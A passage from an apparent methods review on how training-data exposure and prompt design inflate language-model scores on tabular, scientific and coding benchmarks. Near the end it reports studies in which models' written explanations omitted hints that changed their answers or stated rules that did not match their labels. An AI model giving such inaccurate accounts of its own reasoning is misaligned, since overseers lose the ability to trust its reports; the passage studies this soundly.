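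*MemTrial* (2026) asked language models to divide money among asset classes and compared the results with an equal split, both before and after each model's cutoff. Before its cutoff, gpt-4.1-mini beat the equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month on a measure of investment performance. Afterwards it trailed by 0.10, a difference of 0.23. For gpt-5-mini the difference was 0.21. *MemTrial* also tested whether each model could recall past returns from the date alone. Every model could do this for dates before its cutoff but hardly at all for later ones, so the advantage over the equal split disappeared at about the same point as the ability to recall returns.

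### Eleven tables and one large outlier

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison for tabular data. It tested a frozen GPT-4o on five well-known datasets and six newer ones. Through a chain of prompts, GPT-4o described the columns, suggested useful combinations of them and then predicted the label. In one version it also received the most similar labelled rows as in-context examples. The main baseline was AutoGluon, which trains and combines conventional classifiers automatically. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

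| Dataset | AutoGluon | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, similar rows as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older** | | | |
| Heart disease | 74.4 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| Titanic | 78.2 | 72.7 | 80.0 |
| Breast cancer | 99.4 | 94.2 | 98.3 |
| Diabetes | 73.6 | 74.9 | 79.7 |
| Adult | 84.3 | 78.7 | 86.3 |
| *Average* | *82.0* | *79.9* | *86.2* |
| **Newer** | | | |
| Student depression | 83.3 | 76.7 | 79.0 |
| Postpartum depression | 98.0 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
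| Employee satisfaction | 84.3 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| Students' use of AI | 53.0 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Rental prices | 97.9 | 90.3 | 96.6 |
| Intensive-care admission | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.1 |
| *Average* | *82.0* | *73.0* | *76.5* |

AutoGluon averaged 82.0% on both groups, so correcting for difficulty changes almost nothing. The estimated effect of exposure is about 7 points for zero-shot prompts and 10 points for prompts with examples. Sanatizadeh and colleagues conclude that memorisation drove GPT-4o's success on the older data.

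Most of the zero-shot effect comes from the postpartum depression dataset, on which GPT-4o without examples answered "yes" for every woman and scored 33 points below AutoGluon. Leaving this dataset out reduces the estimates to about 2 points for the zero-shot prompts and 6 with examples. Even with all eleven datasets, the estimates are imprecise. Treating the datasets as a sample of those the team might have chosen gives 95% intervals of about −6 to 20 points for the zero-shot prompts and about 0 to 20 with examples.

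The postpartum table also has problems. AutoGluon's accuracy on it rose from 86% with a fifth of the training rows to 92% with half and 98% with all of them. Duplicate survey answers could cause this rise, since a larger training set would contain more copies of the test rows. If so, the baseline is too high and the estimated effect of exposure is too large. The paper also says that all six newer datasets appeared after September 2024, but its reference list dates two of them, including this one, to 2023. If GPT-4o had seen those two in training, its scores on the "new" data would be too high and the estimated effect too small.

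Three of the newer datasets (employee satisfaction, rental prices and intensive-care admission) are private, so exposure is less likely whatever their date. With only these three as the new group, the estimates are about 3.5 and 7 points. The table on students' use of AI provides no evidence about the effect of exposure, because no method predicted its labels better than chance.

The paper lists a different decision threshold for GPT-4o on each dataset, from 0.10 to 0.86, but a fixed 0.50 for AutoGluon. If the team picked GPT-4o's thresholds using the test rows, its reported accuracy is too high on every dataset. The results with examples suggest some benefit from prior exposure, but the zero-shot results are also compatible with no benefit.

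### When new data are not new

A test set released three months after a model's published cutoff could still be in its training data. The cutoff may apply only to the first and largest stage of training, and later stages, known as *post-training*, can use more recent material.

Training cutoffs also differ between model versions with the same name. Bordt and colleagues chose novel datasets that were newer than the original GPT-4, whose cutoff was in 2021, but ran the main experiment with a cheaper version trained on data up to December 2023. One of the novel tables, Spaceship Titanic, had been public since 2022. The newer version did no better than the older one on the memorisation tests, which is reassuring, but those tests can miss exposure.

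New files can also contain old records. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* points out that the same rows reappear under slightly different column names or inside other tables, so a search for exact copies misses them. The intensive-care table that Bordt and colleagues compiled for their 2024 paper came from records that had been public since 2018. Researchers should therefore find out when the records themselves first became public, which can be years before the file was released.

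Newly written questions have a similar limitation. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) used an automated system to write 480 questions about 116 occupations from the websites of regulators, professional bodies and similar sources. One question is about the exposure limit for anaesthetic gases in a veterinary practice, which is in published safety guidance. The answer may therefore have been in the training data for years, even though the question is new. This is appropriate for a test of professional knowledge. The results also show again that exposure need not produce a right answer, since the best of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 62.4% without web access.

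A comparison by date can also have too few new questions to be informative. Suppose 48 of 480 such questions came from documents newer than a model's cutoff, and the model's accuracy was around 60%. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between old and new questions would then extend about 15 points either way. The comparison would usually miss a real drop of ten points, so finding no drop would be only weak evidence that exposure had not raised the score.

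### Disguising the old data

Instead of finding new data, a researcher can change how the old data look while keeping the classification problem the same. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on recognising the data. Bordt and colleagues tried this with four formats:

- The *original* format gives the values as they stand in the file, and the prompt names the dataset.
- The *perturbed* format changes individual digits that don't matter for the label and disguises names and record numbers.
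- The *renamed* format rewords the column names and categories, so that "BMI" becomes "Body mass index", rounds the numbers and no longer names the dataset.
- The *standardised* format replaces the column names with X1, X2 and so on, and puts all numbers on a common scale.

Each prompt also contained 20 labelled examples. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. It leaves out Spaceship Titanic, which describes a fictional event. The standard errors are one to three percentage points, except for intensive care, where they are about five.

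| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Renamed | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memorised, at least in part** | | | | |
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| **Novel** | | | | |
| ACS Income | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| Intensive care | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 |
| FICO | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
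| ACS Travel | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 |

Average accuracy on the memorised datasets fell from 89.2% in the original format to 82.8% in the renamed format. On the novel datasets, which serve as the control, it rose slightly, from 69.0% to 70.3%. Rewording and rounding therefore don't in themselves make the task harder for GPT-4, so memory is the most likely reason accuracy fell on the memorised datasets. The standardised format can't isolate memory, because hiding the names also removes cues to domain knowledge, and accuracy in this format fell on the novel datasets too.

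The choice of format could change a paper's conclusion. On the original Titanic data, GPT-4 beat logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, by 17 points. On the renamed version, its lead was only one point, which is within the margin of error.

Titanic accounts for most of the effect of perturbation. Accuracy fell by an average of four points from the original to the perturbed format across the five memorised datasets, but Titanic fell by 14 points and the other four by an average of only 1.5. Titanic's rows contain the names of real people, and many web pages record who survived, so GPT-4 may have memorised facts about the passengers as well as the file. Perturbation may also have removed some legitimate information, since a title such as "Master" marks a young boy. Few scientific datasets identify people so plainly, so the drop on Titanic is a poor guide to what to expect on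 other datasets.

On Diabetes, the score dropped by only one point, although GPT-4 had memorised much of the table. Either the model made little use of the labels it had seen, or it still recognised the rows after the change. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so a small drop does not prove that exposure had little effect.

Results from later models also show that hiding identifying details does not always stop a model from using what it remembers. In *MemTrial*, gpt-4.1-mini beat the equal split before the cutoff by 0.13 points a month with the dates hidden and 0.08 with them shown, although hiding the dates should have made it harder to match a month with what the model remembered. The model may have identified the period from the other figures in the prompt.

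### Exposing a model deliberately

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure most directly by deliberately exposing a model to the answers. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 families of programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task is a short program with one missing value, such as the threshold in an instruction to list all records above a certain size. The model receives a code name for the task and four possible values. Singh assigned the correct value privately, and nothing in the task reveals it, so a model that has not been exposed to the answer should be right 25% of the time.

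Singh then trained pairs of *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. One adapter in each pair learned the answers to half of the tasks, and the other learned the answers to the rest. Every task therefore has a score from a model trained on its answer and a score from an equally trained model that wasn't given that answer. A difference between the two scores can't be explained by the exposed tasks being easier, or by only one of the models having been trained.

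The table shows accuracy on the original tasks in per cent, followed by the gain from exposure in percentage points. For the last column, Singh renamed the data fields that the program uses.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
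| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Every gain is clearly above zero, but the models memorised only a small share of the answers they were trained on. With four options, a model that has memorised a share *m* of the answers and guesses the rest at random has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.75*m*. By this formula, Gemma had memorised about 14% of the SQL answers and Mistral about 4%, although each answer had appeared 64 times in the training material.

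Rewording the tasks left the gains almost unchanged. The exposed Gemma model's accuracy on the SQL tasks fell by only about 0.4 points after rewording, so a researcher who had only that model and made this comparison would have missed nearly all of the 10.7-point effect. Rewording probably made little difference because the code name stayed the same in every version, so the model could still recall the answer from it. Rewording a trial abstract but leaving in its registration number would be the same mistake. Renaming the fields reduced the gain by about half or more in two of the four cases, even though the code name was still there.

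Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, fine-tuned models to find security flaws in computer code and included some of the test items in the fine-tuning data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. The increase was almost proportional to the amount leaked, as one would expect if each leaked item improves the model's answer to that item and has little effect on its other answers.

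The same team reviewed 72 security papers that use language models. They judged that test data had leaked, or probably had, in at least part of the work in 47 of them. Ten of those 47 papers discussed the problem.

### Why there is no general correction factor

Subtracting the average gain in *LeakScale*, about 6 points, from every score that might be contaminated would not work, because the effect of seeing an item can differ several-fold between two reasonable experiments. In *LeakScale*, the improvement per exposed item was 0.03 to 0.11. In the other exposure experiment, leaking 20% of the items raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, which implies an improvement of very roughly 0.40 to 0.55 on the leaked items themselves. (F1 is not an average over items, so this is only a guide.)

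Part of the difference comes from choices the experimenters made. Singh set the strength of the adapters at 0.28 to 0.44, and a higher setting would presumably have produced larger gains. Singh also cites a 2026 study in which Schaeffer and colleagues varied the number of copies of a test set in the training data. The effect grew with the number of copies, and it also depended on training and on how the model generated its answers. Outsiders know none of these details for a commercial model. A test set may have appeared once among trillions of words of its training data, or hundreds of times near the end of training.

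Models also respond differently to the same exposure. Gemma gained more than Mistral on SQL and less on Python, so neither was consistently more sensitive. Evertz and colleagues found that accuracy in detecting hate speech differed widely between three versions of GPT-4, at 88.7%, 77.2% and 82.5%. Their experiment did not concern exposure, but it shows that applying a measurement from one version to another is risky.

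The starting score also limits how much exposure can add. In *LeakScale* an unexposed model could only guess, so there were up to 75 points to gain. A model that would label 92% of trial abstracts correctly without prior exposure can gain at most 8 points, however well it remembers them.

Deliberately exposing a model to test items is still useful for checking other methods. The experimenter knows which items the model has seen and how much its score rose, so they can check whether a probe flags the right items or whether disguising the items removes the whole effect. A researcher with an open-weight model could run this check on a small scale before relying on either method for the real test.

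### Where to find unseen data

These estimates are all uncertain enough that avoiding exposure is usually better than correcting for it. The surest way to avoid it is to collect new records after the model's cutoff, preferably with the same measurements and labelling rules as an older dataset. ACS Income, for example, is a newer counterpart of Adult. Running a later version of the test on both tables would give the old and new scores needed for the difference-in-differences estimate, and the two tables would differ less in difficulty than unrelated ones.

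Collecting new data is slow, and for a rare disease it may take years to find enough patients. Older records behind access controls are an alternative. Bordt and colleagues suggest that the need to register may have kept the FICO credit data out of GPT-4's training. Approval by a person is a stronger barrier than an online form. In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, Zoellin, Merk and György (2026) compared 34 image models on 39 tasks. They repeated their analysis first without the datasets that some of the models were known to have trained on, and then with only datasets for which a person must approve each request.

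Access controls have practical drawbacks. Sanatizadeh and colleagues point out that using a commercial model means sending records to an outside server, which patient-data rules may not allow. Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers avoids this. The controls also cover only the data file, so published papers may still reveal the dataset's main patterns.

Labels for scientific text are often easier to keep private than the text itself. A team can have experts label published abstracts for a new question and never post the labels. The model may have read the abstracts, but it can't have memorised the labels. This works only if no published text already answers the question. If the question is whether a trial met its primary endpoint, the published article already contains the answer.

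Testing a model on results that don't yet exist gives the strongest protection against prior exposure. In BrainBench, a neuroscience test from 2024, models had to identify which of two versions of an abstract had the real findings and which had altered ones. The real abstracts came from published articles, so a model might have read them. Vivalt reduced this risk in forecasts of economic experiments by using only results from after the training cutoff. It would be stricter still to record the model's dated predictions while the experiments are running and score them when the results arrive. This takes months or years, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

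Data also stop being unseen once researchers publish them. A team that expects to test later models should keep some of its labelled items unpublished from the start. It can then compare a new model's accuracy on the published and unpublished items. If the team split the items at random, the two sets should be equally difficult, and the amount by which accuracy is higher on the published set would directly measure the effect of exposure, within the limits of the sample size.

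## Finding out whether the model uses knowledge, examples or evidence

Suppose a frozen model correctly labels 85% of the patients in a diabetes study, and their records contain no leaked outcomes and are too recent for the model to have memorised. Its accuracy could come from general medical knowledge, a rule learned from the in-context examples, or weighing the evidence about each patient. A hospital that wants to use the model needs to know which, because the three do not transfer equally well to new patients.

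Researchers can test these explanations by changing the prompt or the data in four ways. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for all the accuracy and the two classes are equally common.

| Change | General knowledge, most of the item ignored | A rule learned from the examples | Evidence in the item, weighed using knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the names of features and labels | Falls to about 50% | Little change | Falls to about 50% |
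| Reverse the labels of the examples | Little change | Falls below 50% | Little change |
| Add examples, starting from none | Good with none, then flat | 50% with none, then rises | Good with none, then flat |
| Use invented data with a known rule | Right only where the rule agrees with the obvious sign | Right after enough examples, even if the rule is arbitrary | Right when several findings together decide the label, if the rule makes medical sense |

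Of the four, only invented data can distinguish a model that weighs a patient's findings from one that answers "yes" for everyone with obesity, and only if the data include patients whose other findings outweigh their obesity. Edited items, such as the reversed trial abstracts, can serve the same purpose. Real models often combine knowledge with examples, so their results tend to fall between these patterns.

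### Hiding the names

*From Prompts to Trees* tested four models on six data tables without giving them examples. The masked version replaced "Glucose" with something like "Column 3" and "yes" with "Class 1", and it left out the task description. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 20.14 percentage points. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models in per cent.

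| Table | Origin | Real names | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2018 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 2022 | 79.1 | 39.8 |
| Paddy | Released in 2025, but cited as 2023 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| Students | 2025 | 73.6 | 46.1 |
| Loan | 2025, synthetic | 65.3 | 45.0 |
| Personality | 2025, synthetic | 93.1 | 66.5 |

Memory of individual rows cannot explain the whole pattern. Hiding the names lowered accuracy on the last three tables by an average of 25 points, even though the models are very unlikely to have seen the rows of those tables. The natural explanation is that the names let the models use general knowledge about loans or personality. The models may also have known something about these particular datasets. Kaggle, the competition site that published the two synthetic tables, usually generates such tables from an existing dataset, and a model might have learned that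 dataset's patterns.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the experiment hid the label names as well. Three of the four models scored only 33% to 35% on the masked glioma table, which has two classes. Without examples or label names, the prompt does not identify which kind of tumour is "Class 1". If the class numbers had been swapped, the same answers would have scored 65% to 67%. Averaged over both numberings, any set of answers to a two-class problem scores exactly 50%, however well it separates the classes. To find out what the feature names contribute, a researcher should hide them and keep the label names.

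*LLMTabBench* (Grushina, Temirkhanov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 24 well-known tables, hiding the column names, the task description, both or neither. Without examples, Qwen3-14B had a ranking score of 0.596 with both hidden, 0.660 with only the description shown, 0.678 with only the column names shown and 0.733 with both shown. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did slightly worse with both shown (0.640) than with only the column names (0.653). The paper's results closely match those in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, so the two papers appear to describe the same benchmark.

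The names and description mattered much less once the prompt held many examples. For Qwen3-14B, they added 0.137 without examples, 0.036 with 16 and 0.026 with 64. Knowledge and examples therefore partly replace each other, and a masking test with one number of examples does not predict the result with another.

A model may still recognise what a column represents when its name is hidden. In the masked format that Grushina and colleagues used, a row can still read "x_2 = Bachelor", which plainly refers to education. A column of whole numbers between 18 and 90 looks like age. Putting the numbers on a common scale, as Bordt and colleagues did in their standardised format, removes some of these clues.

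Apart from the masked names, the prompt should keep the same layout. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) replaces each name with an identifier such as "feature_001" and keeps the order and format of the fields. It also warns against using wrong names as the comparison. In published results for a model fine-tuned on tables, correct names beat altered names by 0.09 on a table of credit applicants, but scored 0.13 below a version with values only. The altered names may have misled the model, so the 0.09 gap does not show that correct names helped. The values-only version also changed the layout, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of the names either.

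A model's prior knowledge can also make its predictions less accurate. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested models on predicting numerical properties of molecules from examples, and in several cases hiding what the data were about improved accuracy. It recommends hiding all such information to measure learning from examples, but deciding case by case if the aim is the best prediction.

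### Reversing the labels of the examples

A model that learns only from the examples should follow their labels even when they are wrong. In a two-class problem, if it scores 75% with the true example labels, it should score about 25% when the researcher reverses them all. The score of a model that relies only on its prior knowledge should not change. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because the model may be giving some weight to both sources, or the conflict between them may be disrupting its predictions.

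Randomly shuffling the labels is a weaker test when there are few examples. With two patients labelled "yes" and two labelled "no", one shuffle in six leaves every label as it was. Researchers should therefore average over many shuffles.

In 2022, Min and colleagues found that giving the examples in a prompt random labels barely lowered the accuracy of the models of the time, including GPT-3. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reversed the labels and found that the largest models followed them, often scoring well below chance, while small models mostly kept answering from prior knowledge. The 2022 result therefore doesn't justify assuming that a current model ignores the labels.

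A recent test in biology also found that the examples' labels matter. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) tested three language models and two other prediction models on classifying peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Removing the examples lowered performance, and reversing their labels generally lowered it further. Reversing the labels would not have lowered performance if the models had used the examples only to see what peptides look like. According to the paper, the models may also have used prior knowledge of the peptides or of related published datasets, so the results do not show that they relied on the examples alone.

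Some studies count an answer as correct when it matches the reversed label, which can overstate how much a model has learned. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) used this scoring and concluded that all its models, some with little more than a billion weights, could learn reversed labels. But on a task with two labels, a model that gets 80% of the true labels right without examples gets only 20% of the reversed ones right. If contradictory examples merely made it guess, its score would rise to 50% even though it had learned nothing. Only a score clearly above 50% on the reversed labels shows that a model has learned the new rule.

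### Adding examples, starting from none

A zero-shot score comes from something other than examples in the prompt, so the researcher should measure it even if the final system will use a few-shot prompt. Grushina and colleagues gave models up to 64 examples on their 24 tables. TabPFN, a specialised table model, has no information about what the columns mean and scores 0.5 without examples, the same as guessing.

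| Examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.748 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| TabPFN | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.814 | 0.845 |

The language models start with high accuracy and gain fairly little from more examples, as one would expect if most of their accuracy comes from knowledge (or from memorisation, since these tables are old). TabPFN gets everything from the examples and overtakes all three language models by the time it has 32.

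Grushina and colleagues warn that examples can conflict with a model's knowledge and even lower its performance, but their averages give this only limited support. GLM-4.7 Flash did worse with 64 examples than with 16, but still better than with none. Two models did worse with 16 examples than with none on invented data when the prompt already contained a description and explicit decision rules. Qwen3-14B fell from 0.862 to 0.843 and Qwen3-1.7B from 0.732 to 0.714. Both drops are smaller than the usual variation between draws of examples.

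The clearest cases of examples lowering performance come from legal texts. In *LAMUS* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3 8B at classifying passages from court decisions fell from 67.23% without examples to 53.94% with 100. The examples described generic legal situations, while the test passages came from Texas criminal courts. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports that examples lowered performance in 12 of 21 combinations of model and task. The largest drop was 26 points, on a task with very uneven class sizes. The paper suggests that examples from the rarer classes may have caused the model to predict those classes too often.

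Proboszcz and Cichosz saw the opposite when sorting biomedical abstracts. They used the labelled abstracts most similar to the one under test as examples. The first example brought a large improvement, and later ones brought smaller gains. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results fit the idea that examples help when they resemble the test items and can hurt when they don't.

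The effect of examples also depends on the model. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports each model's score without examples and in five conditions with them. Llama 2 7B scored 93.6% without examples and at most 88.7% with them. Qwen2.5 72B scored 89.1% without examples and at least 99% in four of the five conditions with them.

A longer prompt might lower accuracy whatever the examples contain. With an open-weight model, a researcher can test this by leaving the examples in the prompt but blocking the model's access to them through *attention*, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier parts of the text. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 58.3% without examples and 55.9% with them. Blocking attention from the last position in the prompt to the examples raised the score to 59.3%, so the content of the examples seems to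 have lowered accuracy. The result covers only one compressed model, and the block was incomplete because information from the examples could still reach the last position through the text of the test item.

### Learning a rule from bare numbers

Invented data with a known rule can show whether a model learns from examples when knowledge can't help. Grushina and colleagues generated rows of random numbers and labelled them with small random neural networks. On the simplest data, 16 examples raised Qwen3-14B's ranking score from 0.602 to 0.748. At the next level of complexity, the score rose only from 0.562 to 0.579, and beyond that the examples did not significantly improve any model's results. TabPFN also did worse as complexity rose, so the rules may have been too complex to learn from 16 examples.

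The zero-shot scores on these data look too high. Without examples, a model has no way to predict which rows a random network labels 1, so its score should average 0.5. The reported averages range from 0.52 to 0.61, probably because of the correction used in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, which turns a score of 0.4 into 0.6. If so, the results understate how much the models learned from examples, because they don't count the gain from correcting a reversed ranking.

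Garnelo and Czarnecki studied learning from numeric tables more closely, mainly with Claude Opus 4.6. The model received the labelled rows and the rows to label in a single message, and conventional classifiers received the same data. After using their held-out-class probe to exclude datasets the model had memorised, Garnelo and Czarnecki had 11 benchmark tables on which the conventional classifiers did much better. They tested five possible reasons:

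| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class until the two no longer overlap | The model improved only slightly and remained far behind the conventional classifiers |
| The model cannot follow columns in a text file | Include the label as a column | The model found and copied it almost perfectly |
| Long decimals confuse the model | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
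| The model has to label too many rows at once | Split the test rows into halves or quarters | No effect |
| The table has too many columns | Change the number of columns by random projection | Accuracy fell as columns were added |

A random projection replaces a table's columns with randomly weighted sums of them. For example, columns *x* and *y* might become 0.2*x* + 0.9*y*, 0.7*x* + 0.1*y* and further sums. Sums beyond the first two make the table wider without adding or removing information. Garnelo and Czarnecki applied such projections to 31 datasets, evidently the 11 benchmark tables and 20 invented tasks with two columns each.

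Each conventional classifier did as well or better with more columns, but Claude did worse. With 16 or more columns, it was usually no better than the majority baseline on the benchmark tables. The invented tasks give the clearest evidence, because they started with two columns and every added column was redundant. Claude's accuracy still fell quickly as these tables grew to 64 columns.

When the data had only two columns, Claude behaved much like a method that labels each point from the labelled points around it. On the 20 invented tasks, it saw 60 labelled points and then labelled a grid of 400 positions. A Gaussian process, which gives nearby points similar labels, agreed with it on 91.6% of positions, and copying the label of the single nearest point agreed on 91.0%. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of cases, however they work, so high agreement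 does not show that Claude computes distances. On the wider benchmark tables, none of 252 versions of standard classifiers agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of rows.

The number of rows per query made almost no difference to accuracy, which averaged 64.3% when Claude labelled all the test rows at once, 63.4% when it labelled half at a time and 63.1% when it labelled a quarter at a time. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to save money by labelling several rows together. However, the smallest batches still held about 15 rows for a table of 300, so the experiment did not compare batches with one row per prompt. It also did not include text such as abstracts.

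Claude could not run code or use any other tools. With code, it could have trained a random forest on the labelled rows and returned the forest's answers, and the score would then have measured the random forest. The findings therefore do not apply to an AI agent that can write and run programs, and a high score from such an agent is not evidence that the model itself learned from the examples in its prompt.

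The findings are also weak evidence about tables with meaningful column names, because random projection removes any meaning the columns had. A zero-shot model can do well on a wide table of named medical measurements by using what it learned about those measurements in training. Newer models may also do better on wide tables of bare numbers. Garnelo works for a company that develops a specialised table model, and so has a commercial interest in the result. Other teams can repeat the experiment, though, because the projections are simple and most of the benchmark tables are public.

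### What a written explanation is worth

A model's account of how it reached its answers may not match the labels it gives. For each of the 20 invented tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for its labels and the rule it had used, then drew the boundary that the rule implied. In six tasks, both the labels and the stated rule matched the true pattern. In four, the labels largely matched it but the rule did not, and in the other ten neither did.

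In four of the ten tasks that Claude labelled largely correctly, the rule it stated was wrong. These four tasks matter most, because Claude cannot have produced those labels by following its stated rule. The ten failures are less informative, since Claude might have applied a wrong rule consistently. Garnelo and Czarnecki also judged the matches by eye.

Explanations can also leave out what decided the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, for instance by placing an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates may differ for newer models. A hint in the metadata is very similar to target leakage, so a model may have used a leaked field even if its explanation mentions only glucose and body weight.

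A model's explanation of its answers is still useful as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the explanation is that the model answers "yes" when glucose is above 110 and body mass index is above 30. A researcher can apply this rule to 200 more patients and compare the results with the model's labels. If the rule and the model each give "yes" for 60% of patients, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The rule would therefore describe the model's answers well if the two agreed on 95% of patients, but hardly at all if they agreed on 55%.

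A rule about glucose can also match the labels because the model uses a closely related variable instead. To check this, the researcher can change a patient's glucose from 119 to 100, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no", as the stated rule requires.

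## Measuring transfer from one study to another

A model can use a sensible rule that works at one hospital but fails at another. Suppose it predicts that patients will develop diabetes if their glucose is above 110. If the second hospital measures glucose after breakfast instead of after a fast, many healthy patients will exceed 110 and the model will misclassify them. Tests of transfer measure how accurate a model remains after such changes.

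### Why studies differ

Two studies of the same disease can differ in the people they recruit, the instruments they use, how their laboratories process samples and what they count as a case. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (Parmigiani, 2023) gives the example of a commercial model that warns hospital staff of sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020 because it raised too many false alarms. Many patients by then had COVID-19, and the link between fever and sepsis is different in those patients.

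Statisticians distinguish three kinds of change between studies. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, for example because the second hospital's patients are older. A rule based on sound medical knowledge may still work. In a *label shift*, the share of positive cases changes, which mainly affects thresholds and precision. In a *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes, as when glucose is measured after breakfast, so the rule itself is wrong. Comparing the inputs of two studies can reveal a covariate shift, but detecting a concept shift requires labels from the new study.

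A different label definition can make the task harder even when the topic stays the same. In *Validation of automated paper screening for esophagectomy systematic review*, GPT-4 sorted papers about surgery to remove the oesophagus. It did well when any risk factor from around the time of the operation counted, and less well when only factors from before the operation did.

### What a random split hides

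Suppose two hospitals supply 500 patients each, and 80% of the first hospital's patients are ill but only 20% of the second's. A classifier that identifies the hospital from some quirk of its laboratory can label every patient from the first "ill" and every patient from the second "healthy", and be right 80% of the time without using any information about the disease. The same classifier would do no better than chance at a third hospital, but a random split does not expose this because patients from the first two hospitals appear in both the training set and the test set.

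Most studies of transfer report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score used in earlier sections. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The classifier that only recognises hospitals would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the random split and 0.50 at the third hospital.

Researchers sometimes use random splits to judge how well a classifier will work on new data. Rahman, Shokouhmand and colleagues (2025), in *MicroAIbiome*, used the bacteria in tumour samples to tell five cancers apart. Their best classifier was right for 78.2% of a random test set and 76.9% in cross-validation, and they took this close match as evidence that the method generalises well. The match suggests that the classifier had not overfitted to particular samples, but it provides no evidence about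 samples collected and processed elsewhere, because all the samples came from one archive.

A test can look like a cross-study test without measuring transfer between studies. Soueidan, Idiri and colleagues (2024), in *Pooled analysis of oral microbiome profiles defines robust signatures associated with periodontitis*, combined samples from four studies of gum disease and divided them at random into three new "data sets". Classifiers trained on one data set and tested on another, or trained on two and tested on the third, had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98. Random division gives each data set a similar mixture of the original studies, so these scores do not show how well the classifiers would do in a fifth study.

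### Holding out whole studies

*Leave-one-study-out* testing takes each study in turn as the test set and keeps it out of everything used to build the classifier. *CRC-TrustBench* (Zhang, Cidan and colleagues, 2026) did this for colorectal cancer, using data on the gut bacteria of 1,953 people, 897 with cancer and 1,056 healthy, from 15 studies in ten countries. It compared a random split with holding out whole studies and whole countries. LightGBM is a gradient-boosting classifier, and elastic net is a form of logistic regression that limits the size of its coefficients.

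| Test samples | AUROC: LightGBM | AUROC: elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.874 | 0.865 |
| Whole study held out | 0.827 | 0.809 |
| Whole country held out | 0.821 | 0.782 |

The last two rows are *macro averages*, which give every study or country equal weight whatever its size.

Most of the accuracy carried over to unfamiliar studies, and the loss may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the random split happened to give a fairly high score. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 30 different splits, LightGBM averaged 0.857, which reduces the gap between random splits and held-out studies from 0.047 to 0.030.

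The random and held-out scores also appear to be based on different comparisons. An AUROC for the whole random test set includes comparisons between a cancer patient in one study and a healthy person in another, so a model can raise its score by identifying the study. When the test set is a single whole study, every comparison is between people in that study. Calculating the AUROC within each study for the random split too would make the two scores easier to compare.

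Zhang and colleagues could not calculate an AUROC for two of the 15 studies, because one had 74 healthy people and no cancer patients, and the other had 11 cancer patients and no healthy people. They reported these two scores as not estimable and averaged the other 13.

These were the only two studies from India, so the country test combined them. One study had all the Indian cancer patients and the other had all the healthy people, so any difference between the two laboratories could have been mistaken for a sign of cancer. The Canadian test set had only three people. Leaving Canada out lowers LightGBM's average across countries from 0.821 to 0.801, which means that LightGBM scored a perfect 1 on Canada.

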